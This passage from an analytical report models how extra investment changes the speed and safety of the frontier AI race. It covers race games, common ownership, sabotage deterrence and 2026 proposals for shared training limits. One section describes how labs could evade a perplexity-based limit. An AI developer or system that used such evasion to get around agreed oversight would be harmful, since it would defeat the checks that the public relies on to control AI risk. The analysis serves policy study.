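| Use abroad | No agreed figure | Could raise American use if Gulf sites serve nearby countries, or Chinese use if they run Chinese models |

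## Modelling what extra money does to speed and safety

Money that brings AGI a month closer may also change how much risk the labs take. Researchers have built simple models of this trade-off between speed and safety, and in most of them the danger depends more on which lab gets the money and how hard the labs compete than on the amount.

### Why a bigger lead can mean a safer winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

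A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and building a working AI is worth 1. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and minds a rival's success as much as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can hold back and expect a payoff of s(1 − e). It can also overtake, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and that is then the chance that its AI works. The follower holds back as long as:

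s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, and safety cannot exceed 1. So:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ ÷ e

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, though they explain the follower's choice only in words.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by holding back and no more than 0.2 by overtaking, so it holds back. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could get 0.25 by holding back and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would lower its own safety to overtake.

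| Who gets extra money | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The follower | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Both, with equal gains in capability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

In this model, an investor who wants a safe outcome should back whoever is ahead, because backing the follower makes the leader hurry.

The last row needs careful reading because equal investments do not produce equal gains. If one lab has $100 billion worth of compute and another has $50 billion, an extra $10 billion adds 10% to the first and 20% to the second. Under the formula for converting compute into months, the smaller lab gains almost twice as much time, so an investor who gives every lab the same amount narrows the lead.

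The model does not include time, so it cannot show the added risk of everyone reaching AGI sooner, with less safety research done. It also measures a lead in units of safety, and nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.1 represents. The table is a guide to the direction of each effect, not its size.

Backing the leader also works less well if its progress speeds up its rivals. Dario Amodei (2026) concedes this about Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a leading company can get others to copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads other labs to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that the top is still far too low. If rivals copy a leader's methods within a few months, money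 given to the leader speeds up the whole field and adds little to Δ.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is small, skill counts for little and cutting corners counts for a lot. The table uses their formulas with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, for n teams. (The formulas take other forms when μ is large.)

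| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 1 − μ ÷ (en) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Only its own | 1 − nμ ÷ ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| Everybody's | 1 − μ ÷ (e(n + 1)) | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every row. When all the capabilities are known, this is because adding teams narrows the gap between the best two, which averages μ ÷ (n + 1). The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

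Money affects how many teams can compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Very few of them could pay for a frontier model today, so a fund that rescues a struggling lab may increase the small number of teams that can. But in this model of the race, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on the team in second place, so the $3 billion that Saudi Arabia's Humain put into xAI would matter only if it helped xAI become first or second.

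The race is safest when no team knows its own strength or its rivals', because a team that discovers it is just behind has a reason to take more risk. Once each team knows its own strength, though, publishing every team's strength can reduce the danger. In the table, it lowers the danger for three teams from 81% to 75%, but this benefit disappears at maximum enmity. An investor who sees private results from several labs could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous by revealing them.

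### When a lead does not help

A country that is behind may be more dangerous than one that has caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up, as in the older model. But a very hostile follower that is fairly close will take more risk for a chance at the advantage, and helping it catch up would reduce the risk to both states.

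Chinese public models trail American ones by about three to seven months, which looks close enough for a gamble. It is harder to judge whether the two governments are hostile enough, and the advice depends on the answer. If hostility is moderate, Gulf money that widens the American lead by a few weeks makes the race slightly safer. If it is extreme, the same money could make the race less safe.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can fail to reduce the total risk, because states respond by deploying more powerful versions of it. Some of the money an investor earmarks for safety research may therefore end up increasing speed rather than safety.

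People behave roughly as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option gave faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's choices pushed people towards unsafe development, so their attitude to risk only partly explained their choices.

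In the experiment, the risk fell on the player who took it, as it does in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of the same kind. An AI disaster could hurt everyone, including careful labs, so real developers bear a smaller share of the harm they risk and have less reason to be careful than the players did.

### How much the racing adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race over time, which the older model does not. In its model, three labs each divide their compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and speed but falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of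 what it would have been.

In Gan's main scenario, racing labs put half their compute into capability, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, and fitted other parts of the model to them, so neither figure is an estimate of the real world.

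The more useful result is the reason the labs hurry. Each lab suffers only part of the danger it creates, and each wants to beat the others to the commercial prize. Taking away the contest for the prize closes over 90% of the gap in danger between racing and the common rule. That falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. (The share credited to the contest is smaller if one removes the shared danger first.)

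Gan's equations can also show what extra money would do. Progress rises with the square root of research compute, and compute keeps growing throughout the race. If every lab had 10% more compute and divided it in the same way, the new length T would satisfy:

2^(T ÷ 12) = 1 + (2^(18 ÷ 12) − 1) ÷ √1.1, so T = 17.5 months

The race would end half a month earlier, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 76%. Even 28% more compute, the extreme case for Gulf money in 2026, would shorten the race by only 1.4 months and raise the chance of catastrophe to about 78%. A common rule would change the result far more than any plausible change in Gulf investment.

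Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that labs race harder when there are more of them, and describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. The models conflict on secrecy. Gan reports that Fudenberg and Koh, also in 2026, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The models probably differ because knowing a rival's position tempts the trailing firm to gamble in a one-off race, but exposes cheating in a lasting agreement.

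### An investor with a stake in every lab

MGX owns parts of OpenAI, Anthropic and, through SpaceX, xAI, so it gains whichever of them wins. Under the economic theory of common ownership, companies with the same owners may compete less fiercely. If one airline cuts its fares, it takes passengers from its rivals. A shareholder who owns only that airline gains, but one who owns all of them gains on one holding and loses on the others. Weaker competition between airlines means higher fares, but if AI labs did the same, they might have less reason to skimp on safety.

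The best-known evidence is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018), which compares fares on American air routes between 2001 and 2014 with a measure that combines the airlines' market shares and the overlap among their shareholders. The paper estimates that fares were 3–7% higher on the average route than they would have been with separate owners. Part of the study uses BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, which changed the overlap for reasons largely unrelated to any particular route.

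Other economists dispute the result. Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, used a different method on the airline industry and found no evidence that common owners raised fares. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, traced the original correlation to the market shares in the measure rather than to the airlines' ownership or control. The correlation also depended on how much control the original study assumed shareholders kept while an airline was bankrupt. This is a serious criticism because market shares can move with fares for many reasons unrelated to ownership.

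Sceptics also ask how shareholders would influence the person who sets fares. An owner could vote for particular directors or talk to the chief executive. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer, Giné and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less direct route. It finds that where common ownership is greater, managers' pay depends less on their own company's performance, which gives them less reason to compete for customers. All of these routes require owners to have some influence over managers.

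The race model shows how strong that hold would have to be. Suppose an investor owns equal parts of two labs and gets 1 whichever succeeds. If the follower's managers give the investor's interests a weight w, their enmity falls from e to (1 − w)e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2:

| Weight on the shared investor | Follower's enmity | Leader's safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1.2%, MGX's estimated share of Anthropic's votes | 0.494 | 0.405 |
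| 20% | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 1 |

A stake like MGX's changes almost nothing. To have a larger effect, MGX would also need influence at the lab in second place, because the leader is reacting to what that lab might do. MGX cannot know years ahead which lab will be second.

Amazon is a better candidate for this kind of influence because it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic and could slow Anthropic down by delaying its access to computing power. Google's position is even odder because it owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it.

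Gan's common rule maximises the three labs' combined payoff, so it is close to what a single owner in full control of them would choose. But actual owners have other interests. Gan leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, and an investor with shares in every lab profits when the whole industry grows faster. MGX might prefer a race in which all its companies raise money at ever higher valuations, as long as it can sell its shares before anything goes wrong. If MGX asked the labs to slow down together, the labs could face trouble under American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors even when a shareholder arranges them.

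### If a dash for dominance invites sabotage

In the models so far, rivals can respond only by speeding up, but governments can also try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would try to stop a rival from building AI powerful enough to dominate it. It might start with espionage, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally bomb data centres. Each side knows that the other could do this, so neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

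Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, China has a strong reason to stop America from getting there, and a race could start the war it was meant to help America win. Katzke and Futerman add that racing makes loss of control more likely, and that whoever controlled such a system could overpower democratic institutions at home.

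The dispute depends partly on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises are worthless unless somebody enforces them. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that supporters of racing overestimate its rewards and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

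Supporters of racing reply that China will pursue AGI anyway, so holding back would only give China the lead. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. The American chips that Beijing left waiting in Hong Kong are some evidence against an all-out Chinese race, but Chinese leaders might act differently if they believed the US was close to winning.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a training run that crosses a dangerous threshold may look like any other, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. An attacker also could not be sure that sabotage would work or that the victim would not retaliate with force. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*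 (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the alternatives are worse. Even if they are right, a threat is not credible when nobody has agreed what would trigger it.

In the Iran war, drones put large data centres in the UAE and Bahrain out of action for months. Attacking one in Texas would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own soil, so Gulf sites are the easiest part of America's computing capacity for an enemy to threaten. If the UAE moves some of its campus underground, that will make the site harder to attack and weaken any deterrence that relies on its vulnerability.

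A privately funded dash to AGI is less conspicuous than a government programme. But Chinese officials judge what America can do as well as what it announces, and several labs with hundreds of billions of dollars between them could look to Beijing much like a national project.

### The proposals to slow down

In autumn 2026 the heads of the two largest independent labs began asking for limits on their own industry. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a set of safety controls and audits with no penalties and no limit on speed.

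OpenAI's chief scientist then suggested using perplexity to measure a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Lower scores mean better predictions, and researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores over time, even though this would show competitors where the company stood. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

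Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. In natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a 50% probability. Davidmanheim objects that the labs' scores are not comparable, because Anthropic divides each word into more pieces than OpenAI does, which makes every piece easier to guess and lowers Anthropic's score.

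On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before a lab passes each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

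Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which labs reward a model for good answers and successful actions. A limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning.

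Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. A rule based only on pretraining loss would have treated the two models the same.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes other ways labs could get around a perplexity limit. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Labs could also keep discovering better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if an independent third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay gives more time.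 They think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by testing every lab's models on the same text.

### Could heavily financed labs keep to a limit?

Anthropic has already slowed down a little. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

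Anthropic can afford the delay, since it had access to almost $250 billion after its listing. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so leaving one idle for six weeks would waste about $1 billion, but Anthropic can use the chips for customers or other research in the meantime. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the news, although other things may have moved the price that day.

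Equity makes this sort of restraint easier because the company does not have to repay shareholders by a fixed date, and sovereign funds are among the most patient shareholders. Contracts allow less flexibility. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, and its suppliers will expect payment whether or not it trains a new model. A lab that borrowed or signed leases expecting rapid growth could easily survive a six-week pause but be ruined by a two-year one, so the terms of its funding matter as much as the amount.

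Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic or OpenAI to speed up. Anthropic's founders control its votes, and a non-profit appoints OpenAI's directors. OpenAI is more exposed to pressure because it may need more money from its private investors. OpenAI has said that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost".

The main difficulty is how other labs respond. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the same rule bound everyone. Anthropic's delay helps OpenAI, Google and xAI catch up or pull ahead. By the logic of the older race model, a leader that gives up part of its lead may later feel obliged to take more risks to keep the rest.

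If every American lab stopped for six weeks and Chinese labs did not, the Americans would lose between a fifth and almost half of a lead of three to seven months. Gan's common rule adds 51 months to the race, many times what that lead could cover. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

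Rivals might be able to reach an agreement without fully trusting each other. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Each side keeps to the pact out of self-interest, but when the prize is large, the pact works only for certain sizes of the gap between leader and follower. Investment that changes the gap could help such a deal or make it impossible.

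Investors could also support a limit directly. A fund with stakes in several labs could promise to keep financing any lab that pauses under a shared rule, and to deny new money to any that breaks it. MGX is too small to enforce this alone, since Anthropic could replace its money within days. Labs would find it much harder to ignore Amazon, Nvidia and the Gulf funds acting together. None of these investors has publicly offered such terms, and each would have to give up the chance of backing a lab that broke the rule and won the race.
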